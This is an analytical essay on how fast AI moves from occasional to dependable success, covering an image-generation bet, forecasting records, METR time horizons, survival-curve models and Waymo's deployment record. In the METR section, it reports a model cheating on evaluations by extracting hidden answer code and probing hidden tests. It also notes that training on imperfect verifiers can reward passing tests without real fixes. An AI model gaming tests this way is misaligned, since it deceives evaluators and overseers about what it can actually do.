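| Scene | Imagen, 2022: Alexander's verdict | Imagen, 2022: raters' verdict | DALL-E 3, 2024: correct images out of 10 | GPT-4o, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat wearing a top hat | Pass | Pass | 9 | Pass |
| Farmer holding a red basketball | Pass | Fail | 2 | Pass |
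| Llama with a bell on its tail | Pass | Split | 0 | Pass |
| Astronaut holding a fox in lipstick | Fail | Fail | 0 | Pass |
| Raven with a key in its mouth | Fail | Fail | 0 | Pass |

The cat and farmer scenes count the same under the bet, although DALL-E 3 got the cat right nearly every time and the farmer on only one try in five. It failed all ten tries at each of three other scenes, but ten tries are too few to show that it could never get them right.

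GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's image generator in June 2025, drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. Gwern, the judge named in the original terms, ruled that Alexander had won. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* concedes that the earlier judges were right, because the older models had got some scenes right by coincidence. The gap between occasional and regular success closed quickly, at least on these five scenes. Only seventeen months earlier, one of the models had needed luck to draw a red basketball.

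### Did winning the bet show understanding?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won but objected to his saying that AI had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and a developer could have created extra examples to fix a famous failure. Marcus wrote new prompts and found half a dozen failures in under an hour. In one, he asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it got the image wrong four times in a row.

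Marcus also reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. This scene was new, so memorising the bet's prompts can't fully explain the model's success. Image generation had improved more generally, and Marcus agreed that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2.

Alexander had addressed part of the objection in the post Marcus was answering. He showed GPT-4o failing on a harder prompt he wrote, which asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper headline and a raven holding a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, though he admitted he couldn't prove the comparison. He expected models to cope once they could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue. In his view, shallow pattern-matching and real understanding differ only in degree. Astral Codex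 Ten lists earlier claims that AI could never do certain things without understanding, and those claims failed too.

At 95% confidence, five successes on five scenes are compatible with an average success rate as low as 55%, and four failures on one prompt are compatible with a rate as high as 53%. The results suggest that Marcus's prompt was harder for GPT-4o than the bet's scenes, but the samples are too small to show how much harder.

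A better test would use new scenes with a growing number of relations, many images of each, and judges who hadn't seen the prompts. If a model gets each relation right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will draw scenes with three relations correctly 73% of the time and scenes with ten relations 35% of the time. That smooth decline would fit Alexander's view that the difference is one of degree. If the model instead did well on familiar kinds of relation but very badly on unfamiliar ones, the result would fit Marcus's view better.

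### Restating a claim that has failed

People make two mistakes in these cases. Some conclude from ordinary failures that a model cannot do a task, as did anyone who read Lacker's transcript and ignored his warning about prompts. It is also a mistake to treat one success as proof that a model can do the task reliably, which is roughly what Alexander did with Imagen. Somebody usually corrects the first mistake in public, often within months, by posting a success. The second can last much longer, because exposing it requires running the same task many times to get a success rate, which is less interesting to report.

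Some sceptical claims hold up well when restated as claims about success rates. "GPT-3 cannot recognise nonsense" was false, but "GPT-3 with this prompt doesn't reliably tell nonsense from an unusual question" was true when Davis tested it. By January 2024, "Image models cannot put the basketball in the farmer's hands" was also false, though DALL-E 3 still failed on eight images out of ten. A success rate describes only one model on one date, and this second restatement was out of date by June 2025.

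Vitor's claim is harder to defend. He gave a reason why ordinary progress would not be enough and agreed on terms that would settle the question, which the models then met. He could still argue that GPT-4o composes scenes unreliably, but that would be a new claim, not based on his original reason.

Restating a claim is a fair correction if the speaker meant dependable performance all along, or admits that the old claim has failed. Marcus does well on both counts. He wrote in a June 2022 essay that the question was whether the general kind of failure could be reproduced, whatever happened to the specific prompts, and in 2025 he conceded the bet before making his objection. Restating moves the standard when someone declares a task impossible in principle, sees a system do it, and then says their point was that it doesn't do it every time. Introducing a harder task at that moment also moves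 the standard, unless the speaker withdraws the first claim.

The new claim should also be falsifiable. Marcus predicted that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. The prediction has a date, but "easy to find" is vague, since even a model that drew 99% of scenes correctly would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 images. Six failures in an hour of manual testing suggest a failure rate well above 1%, but only on prompts that an expert designed to be difficult. Optimists can also be careless about this asymmetry, because "AI has mastered this" is a universal claim that a single failure refutes.

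### Do people remember a fair sample?

A list of failed claims that AI could never do something is a poor guide to how often sceptics are wrong. A refutation happens on a particular day and makes a good story, but people rarely announce that a model still can't do a task. Such lists also tend to feature confident statements by famous people, because those are the easiest to find.

Forecasts collected in advance avoid most of this. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for experts in various fields and superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that there were 169 participants and that 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025, including three about AI benchmarks. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities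 that the two groups had assigned to the results that language models achieved.

| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The same general improvement in language models raised all three scores, so the three underestimates are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be. General pessimism about technology doesn't explain them, because the same participants overestimated progress in climate technology.

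Newer surveys by the institute show the same pattern. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This is less dramatic in light of a reader's comment that the set had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. Respondents were also forecasting the best score by any model, a measure of peak performance that a lucky run can raise.

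Models also came close to exceeding forecasts on a more demanding measure. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a software task can be, in skilled-human working time, for a model to complete it 80% of the time. In a spring 2026 survey, when the record was 1.5 hours, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This suggests that forecasters had underestimated what models can do fairly consistently, as well as their occasional lucky successes, although 80% is still far below what most firms would call dependable.

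People can learn from such errors, though not everyone does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a series of forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt organised between 2021 and 2023. Machine learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated benchmark scores at first. By the second year the researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in its 2025 survey was about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups over 18 months and found that mostly only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18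 months.

Famous optimistic predictions have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 loud public forecasts and counts one of the five settled ones as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other four were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, join the workforce as agents in 2025 and become smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site is small and selects loud forecasts, so the 20% success rate means little. But three of the four misses were about everyday work, where occasional successes don't count for much, while the correct forecast was about a competition in which AI had to succeed only once.

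## How long does dependable performance take to follow a first success?

On software tasks, AI systems have recently taken roughly eight to fourteen months to go from succeeding half the time to succeeding 80% of the time. Reaching 99% probably takes two to four years, but nobody has measured that delay, and fitting a different curve to the same data changes the estimate. Most of the evidence comes from METR's time horizons, which are the lengths of tasks that a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans.

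### What a time horizon measures

METR first times people. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

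$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\log_2(h/t)}}$$

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. The average β on the original tasks was roughly 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), so each doubling multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8.

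A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would often need less time.

METR uses a 50% success rate because it is the easiest to estimate. Estimating a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could determine the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach 99%.

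METR's headline 50% figure gives little indication of whether anyone could depend on a system, and Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. But METR also publishes 80% horizons, which doubled every 213 days in its original data, compared with 212 days for the 50% horizons. METR expects similar trends at higher success rates, though, as Marcus points out, there are no data at 95% or 99% to confirm this.

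A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the agent's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A delay calculated from time horizons therefore applies to a whole class of tasks, while the success rate on a single task can jump from zero to one when a new model comes out.

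### Horizons at 50% and 80%

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5.2 |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from METR's older set of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the method, found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. Opus 4.5 is an outlier, with an excellent 50% horizon for its time and an unremarkable 80% one. AXRP's podcast interview with a METR researcher, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), mentions only the 50% figure when introducing the model, as most press coverage did.

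Mythos Preview has only a lower limit at 50% because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The next reading was worse. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work designed to reveal the hidden tests. The result depends on how METR counts these runs:

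| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | |

The estimates are far apart because the suite has few long tasks, and discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of those long tasks. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR does not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

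METR has since been testing models on harder work. In September, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 five difficult tasks, one of them based on a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR's next general update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as tasks that are more open-ended.

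### Turning the ratio into a delay

Suppose a system's 50% horizon has just reached one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. The 80% horizon has to double twice to reach one hour. If both horizons double every D months, the delay is

$$\text{delay}=D\,\log_2\frac{T_{50}}{T_{80}}$$

where T₅₀ and T₈₀ are the two horizons. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, the doubling time over the whole period since 2019 was still 196 days, or about seven months. Recent estimates are closer to four months. A ratio of four therefore gives a delay of 14 months at the long-run pace and eight months at the recent one. With the ratio for Opus 4.5, the delays would be 24 and 14 months.

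Two comparisons suggest that the 80% horizon reaches a given length roughly eight to 14 months after the 50% horizon does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a 50% horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025. The best 80% horizons were still around half an hour in November 2025, but the record was 1.5 hours in spring 2026, shortly before METR published its figure for Mythos Preview. The 80% horizon therefore passed 59 minutes between nine and 14 months after the 50% horizon did. GPT-5 reached a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and Mythos Preview passed that length at 80% about eight months later. Neither comparison is exact, because METR changed its tasks in between.

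The ratio is a slightly awkward measure of reliability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than two-minute ones. Outside this range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model whose 80% horizon falls in the flat range can have a large ratio without being especially unreliable.

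One way around this is to track the odds of success on tasks of a fixed length. Going from 50% to 80% means raising the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, whatever the length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives suitable figures for coding agents doing research tasks inside the company:

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 | Time to go from 50% to 80% at this pace |
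|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 9 months |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 8 months |

The estimates in the last column hold if the odds keep multiplying at the same rate. The resulting delay is close to the one from METR's horizons, though the tasks differ and this calculation doesn't use a doubling time. At the same pace, going from 50% to 99% would take 25 to 31 months.

That assumption may be too generous at high success rates. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from company data that AI agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. His OpenAI figure already adjusts for faulty tools and for ambiguous or unsolvable requests, which limit the measured success rate however good the model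 is. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

### Ord's constant-hazard model

To estimate delays beyond 80%, one needs a theory of how success falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest one. He assumed that an agent runs a constant risk of failing for each minute a person would need for the task. The agent's success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and its 50% horizon is its half-life:

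$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

One would expect this if a long task were a chain of steps that all had to succeed. Doubling the length of a task would then square the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This also explains how an agent can manage an eight-hour task but not a 16-hour one that consists of two such tasks in a row.

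The horizon at any other success rate q follows from the formula:

$$\frac{T_q}{T_{50}}=\frac{\ln(1/q)}{\ln 2}$$

For q = 0.8, this ratio is 0.32. For q = 0.99, it is about one seventieth, so an agent with a one-hour half-life would be 99% reliable only on tasks of less than a minute. Ord converted the ratios into delays, rounded to whole years, using a seven-month doubling time. The last column gives the delays for a four-month doubling time.

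| Success rate | Horizon as a share of T₅₀ | Ord's delay after T₅₀ | Delay at a 4-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 1 year | 7 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 2 years | 11 months |
| 99% | 1/70 | 4 years | 24 months |
| 99.9% | 1/700 | 6 years | 38 months |

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. This adds about two years to the wait for dependable performance at the slower pace of progress, or 13 months at the faster one.

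Ord found that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic one, with one parameter instead of two. But it didn't fit the human results. People succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting 1.5 hours, so a constant risk of failure would have reduced their success rate to 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. People may be better at repairing their earlier mistakes. Ord also noted another possible explanation, that the human data combined people of different ability. If some people have a long half-life and others a short one, most successes on long tasks come from the first group, and the combined success rate falls more slowly than the early results would suggest.

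*Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) adds that if the horizons at every success rate double together, the risk of failure has halved at every stage of a task, whatever the shape of the curve of success against task length. New models would then make fewer uncorrected mistakes per hour of work, and the curve would stretch to longer tasks but keep its shape.

### Hamilton's reanalysis and Ord's correction

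In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) tested whether the risk really was constant. He fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis, to METR's data:

$$S(t)=e^{-(\lambda t)^k}$$

The scale λ sets the overall level of risk, and the shape k sets how the risk changes during the task. With k = 1 the risk is constant, as in Ord's model. With k below 1 the risk falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

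Every model had a k below 1. The best models were between 0.6 and 0.9, and people were at 0.37. Each time the task length doubles, the risk falls by 24% at k = 0.6 and by 35% at k = 0.37. Newer models had a much lower λ than older ones, but k had not changed with model size or over time.

Ord accepted the result within days. In a note of 4 February, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he wrote that AI agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate. He gave little weight to the fit alone, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits better. He was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. He took a typical value for AI agents to be about 0.6. A person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would then do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

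The "falling risk" finding is weaker evidence about error recovery than it sounds. METR's data record whether each run succeeded and how long a person would need for the task, but not when during a run the agent went wrong. The curve compares short tasks with long ones, and a suite that mixes easy and hard tasks would produce a k below 1 even if the risk were constant within each task. Ord had raised this possibility in his original paper.

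The Weibull curve also fitted the data no better overall than METR's. Hamilton found that each curve fitted better for seven models. The two nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success, where most of the data are, but diverge at the extremes. According to Ord, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is one twentieth of METR's. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

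The table shows how the choice affects the delay, assuming a doubling time of four months. The last column gives the time to go from a success rate of 0.07%, which gives an even chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, to a rate of 93%, which gives an even chance of ten successes in a row.

| Curve | 99% horizon of a system with a 16-hour 50% horizon | Delay from 50% to 80% | Delay from 50% to 99% | Delay from 0.07% to 93% |
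|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 14 minutes | 7 months | 24 months | 27 months |
| METR's logistic, β = 0.6 | 5 minutes | 9 months | 31 months | 66 months |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 50 seconds | 11 months | 41 months | 45 months |

METR's curve gives the longest delay in the last column because it predicts occasional successes on tasks far beyond a system's horizon, so the first success comes very early. The figures are illustrative because they assume that progress continues at its recent pace and that all tasks of a given length are alike.

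With these average values, the Weibull and logistic 99% horizons differ about sixfold, which would put the two delays ten months apart. Ord's twentyfold difference, which presumably reflects curves fitted to particular models, would put them 17 months apart.

The curves were not meant to be extrapolated this far. A Weibull curve with the human k of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours implies that skilled professionals are 99% reliable only on tasks lasting less than 0.06 seconds. Measuring a real 99% horizon would require many short tasks. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

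A LessWrong post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, argues that measuring AI by a fixed success rate at every task length underestimates its progress towards human level, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. An agent could match them on day-long tasks while still failing most of the time. The post estimates that AI will reach human level in early 2026, or in late 2026 against a stronger human baseline. Comparing success rates with people's is a reasonable way to judge whether AI has caught up with METR's contractors. It doesn't help a firm that needs the job done, and employees who get stuck can usually ask somebody.

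### How rare successes become common

AI developers can use reinforcement learning to turn occasional successes into frequent ones. A model makes several attempts at a task, a verifier scores them, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. A common version compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same task. If the attempts all fail or all succeed, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that task.

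If a model attempts a task 16 times, the attempts include both successes and failures 97% of the time when its success rate per attempt is 20%, but only 15% of the time when the rate is 1% and 1.6% of the time when it is 0.1%. A task becomes trainable once the model solves it occasionally, which is why a high pass@k can come before a higher pass@1, as it did when Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B.

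A simpler method is to keep the outputs that pass the verifier and train the model to imitate them. If the coding agent with p = 0.2 makes 20 attempts at each of 1,000 bugs, about 4,000 fixes will pass. Easy tasks produce far more passing outputs than hard ones, so developers may limit the number they keep from each task. The improved model can then attempt harder tasks and produce the next set of training examples.

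Both methods amplify whatever the verifier accepts. When p is low, most of the fixes that pass an imperfect test suite can be wrong, and training on them teaches the model to pass tests without fixing the problem. Such training could produce behaviour like GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to look for hidden test suites, although METR did not establish the cause.

Error recovery especially helps agents with long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time. If any mistake ends the run, it succeeds 37% of the time. If it notices and repairs four out of five mistakes, 0.2% of steps do lasting damage, and it succeeds 82% of the time. Repairing a share r of mistakes multiplies the length of task the agent can complete at a given success rate by about 1/(1 − r). Going from 80% to 90% repaired doubles that length, even if the agent makes mistakes as often as before. Kwa and colleagues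 listed greater reliability and self-awareness in carrying out tasks among the reasons AI agents can complete longer tasks, along with better reasoning and tool use.

All this works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that recent progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up in the same way. Dependable self-driving cars, for which rare failures matter most, took much longer to follow the first demonstrations.

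### Does training add new abilities?

Reinforcement learning clearly raises pass@1. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets a model solve problems it could not solve before, or only makes existing successes more frequent.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and solved more of the problems when given many attempts, often hundreds. The correct reasoning that the trained models produced was already fairly probable under the original models. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes sampling more efficient but leaves the model within its original limits, and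 sometimes narrows them. Training on a stronger model's outputs did extend those limits.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten tasks on a single attempt. Training raises that chance to 90% on seven tasks and lowers it to zero on the other three. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 63%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 70%. The training concentrates the model's attempts on approaches that usually work and eliminates unusual ones that were occasionally right.

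One reply was that many of the original models' late successes might be lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if another language model judged its reasoning correct too. On that measure, the trained model they examined stayed ahead on competition mathematics however many attempts each model had. This weakens the original case for mathematics more than for programming, where guesses rarely pass a good test suite. Yue and colleagues had also checked some of the original models' reasoning by hand and found that it was sometimes valid, even on hard problems.

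Another reply was that the training had been too short. For *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including logic puzzles, with measures to keep its outputs varied. The trained model solved some tasks that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts. The gains were largest where the original model had been weak. On some mathematics tasks where the original was already strong, the trained model did worse than the original when both had many attempts. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) then found that models trained this way gained some new solutions but generally lost more old ones.

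These results are fairly consistent with each other. Short training on familiar problems mostly raises p where it was already above zero, and longer training on varied problems can add something new. No experiment can show that the original model's p was exactly zero. If it was one in a million, training only made an existing success more frequent. For a user, though, an increase from one in a million to one in two turns a system that can't do the task into one that can.

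The dispute affects the delay. If training mainly amplifies rare successes, the first success on a task that a computer can check is a fairly good sign that frequent success will follow, perhaps within a model generation or two. Where checking depends on human judgement, developers get far less feedback to train on, and there may be no successes to amplify. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its November update, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

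## Why does deployment lag behind demonstrations?

Self-driving cars have had one of the longest documented gaps of any AI technology between a good demonstration and everyday use. In the summer of 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%. They worked the pedals and took the wheel for the other 52 miles. The general public could not hail a car with nobody at the wheel until 25 years later, when Waymo opened that service in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020.

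Self-driving cars took a long time to go from demonstration to deployment, partly because they meet so many rare situations and partly because nobody can easily check their driving before a mistake does harm. People have put far less reliable systems to work where checking is easy, as in much of programming.

### From a perfect ride to a taxi service

A short, flawless ride is weak evidence that a self-driving car is safe, because a car that made a dangerous mistake every 100 miles on average would still complete a ten-mile ride without one nine times out of ten. Andrej Karpathy, who later led self-driving at Tesla, rode around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014. He told Dwarkesh Patel in an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the drive was perfect and that he thought the technology was very close.

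People who had seen far more than one ride were also too optimistic. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo announced deals in 2018 for up to 82,000 cars from Jaguar and Chrysler, but had only about 2,000 in commercial service in August 2025. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, after its subsidiary Cruise had run hundreds of them. Access to the technology didn't protect these people from the mistake, though these are famous misses, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail.

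Waymo has grown quickly since then. It had 4,000 cars in 15 American cities in October 2026 and wanted 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Ramirez, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*). In September it provided 1.53 million driverless rides in California, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). That is a little over a third of the million weekly rides it planned to reach across all its cities by the end of 2026 (Observer, *Waymo Co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana on What’s Next*, 2025).

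Waymo's safety record is good. Through June 2026, the company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The published figures imply about three such crashes, compared with an expected 58. With so few crashes, the estimate is uncertain, but even the upper limit at 95% confidence, an average of nine, would be 85% below the human rate. Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and Quartz (2026) notes that the research has passed peer review. The human benchmark excludes freeways.

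Waymo has had less success on freeways. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo opened California freeways to its robotaxis in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and started again in July. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from freeways, after three robotaxis entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame and another tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere else too. It had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, by the company's count, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The Carnegie Mellon minivan drove mostly on highways in 1995, with the advantage of two researchers on board. Thirty-one years later, no Waymo was carrying passengers on an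 American freeway.

### Does every nine cost the same?

Karpathy explains the long wait as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine and a system that works 99% of the time has two. He claims that each further nine takes the same amount of work. If q₀ is the failure rate at the first demonstration, W the work done since then and w the work per nine, the failure rate q is

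$$q = q_0\cdot 10^{-W/w}$$

Raising a system's success rate from 90% to 99% removes 90 failures per 1,000 attempts, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% takes the same effort and removes only nine. A developer who spent a year on the first step will therefore see much less visible improvement from the next year's work.

It isn't obvious why each added nine of reliability, a tenfold cut in the failure rate, should take the same amount of work. If a problem occurs once in a million miles, engineers need about ten million miles of driving to see ten examples of it. At the next nine, when problems are ten times rarer, they need about 100 million. The work per nine can stay constant only if each failure takes less work to find and fix as failures get rarer. A growing fleet helps by collecting miles faster. Waymo's total rose from just over 220 million miles in March 2026 to 271 million in June,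 an increase of about 50 million miles in three months.

Testing the claim requires a definition of failure, and the number of nines depends heavily on that definition. The first two rows below come from Hubbard's figures for California from July to September 2026. The other rows come from Waymo's cumulative data for five cities.

| What counts as a failure | Rate | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|
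| A stop in which remote staff help the car | 4.9 per 1,000 miles | about 200 |
| Any collision, however minor | 6.0 per million miles | about 170,000 |
| A crash with any reported injury | 0.67 per million miles | about 1.5 million |
| A crash with a serious injury or death | about 0.011 per million miles | about 90 million |

The same cars have between two and eight nines of reliability per mile (99% to 99.999999%), depending on the measure. The measures also improve at different speeds. Collisions per million miles fell by about 40% in one quarter, while the rate of remote help did not change.

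Karpathy estimates that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, which would be 20 to 30 months for each. Reports that companies file with California suggest a slower pace for Waymo. Google's test cars went about 1,200 miles between reported human takeovers in 2015, and Waymo's went about 13,000 in 2019, a roughly tenfold improvement, or one nine, in four years. This measure is rough because companies chose where to test. Neither figure measures how much work went into each nine. Spending on self-driving changed a great deal over the period, so even if each nine took the same amount of work, it might not have taken the same amount of time.

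Some problems have also continued after attempts to fix them. Waymo recalled over 3,000 cars in December 2025 because they were driving past stopped school buses, and said it had already updated the software on all of them in November. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the known violations happened after the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes another recall, which followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, a situation few people would have thought to test.

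Failures that share a cause can be worse than their average rate suggests. The cars in a fleet run much the same software, so they share its weaknesses, as when three robotaxis drove into the same closed zone. Nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents that Waymo described, and they would hardly affect the crash statistics. But CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the regulator said it was concerned that the incursions kept recurring after Waymo had taken corrective action.

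This history supports Karpathy's broader point that the rare cases take most of the time. It doesn't show that each nine costs the same, and nobody has published the spending figures that would. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan likewise expect that, for AI agents, going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also think that unsupervised, high-stakes work needs three to five nines. They present this as their own view, which could be wrong.

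### When is an unreliable agent worth using?

How many nines a job needs depends on what failures cost and how cheaply somebody can catch them. Suppose an agent processes invoices with reliability p. Each success saves V in staff time and each error that nobody notices costs L. A person can review the output at a cost of c per invoice, and the review catches a share d of the errors. If a caught error costs nothing beyond the review, the average gain per invoice is

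$$\text{unattended: } pV-(1-p)L \qquad\qquad \text{reviewed: } pV-c-(1-p)(1-d)L$$

In one hypothetical case, an agent processes invoices with 90% reliability, and the firm gains $20 from each success and loses $500 from each error. Without review, the firm gains an average of $18 per invoice from successes and loses $50 from errors, for a net loss of $32. If the firm spends $3 per invoice on a review that catches 95% of errors, the average loss from errors falls to $2.50, and the firm makes a net gain of $12.50 per invoice even though the agent is no more reliable.

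Review has to be much cheaper than doing the work. If a reviewer had to redo most of the calculation, at a cost of $16, using the agent would lose the firm 50 cents per invoice.

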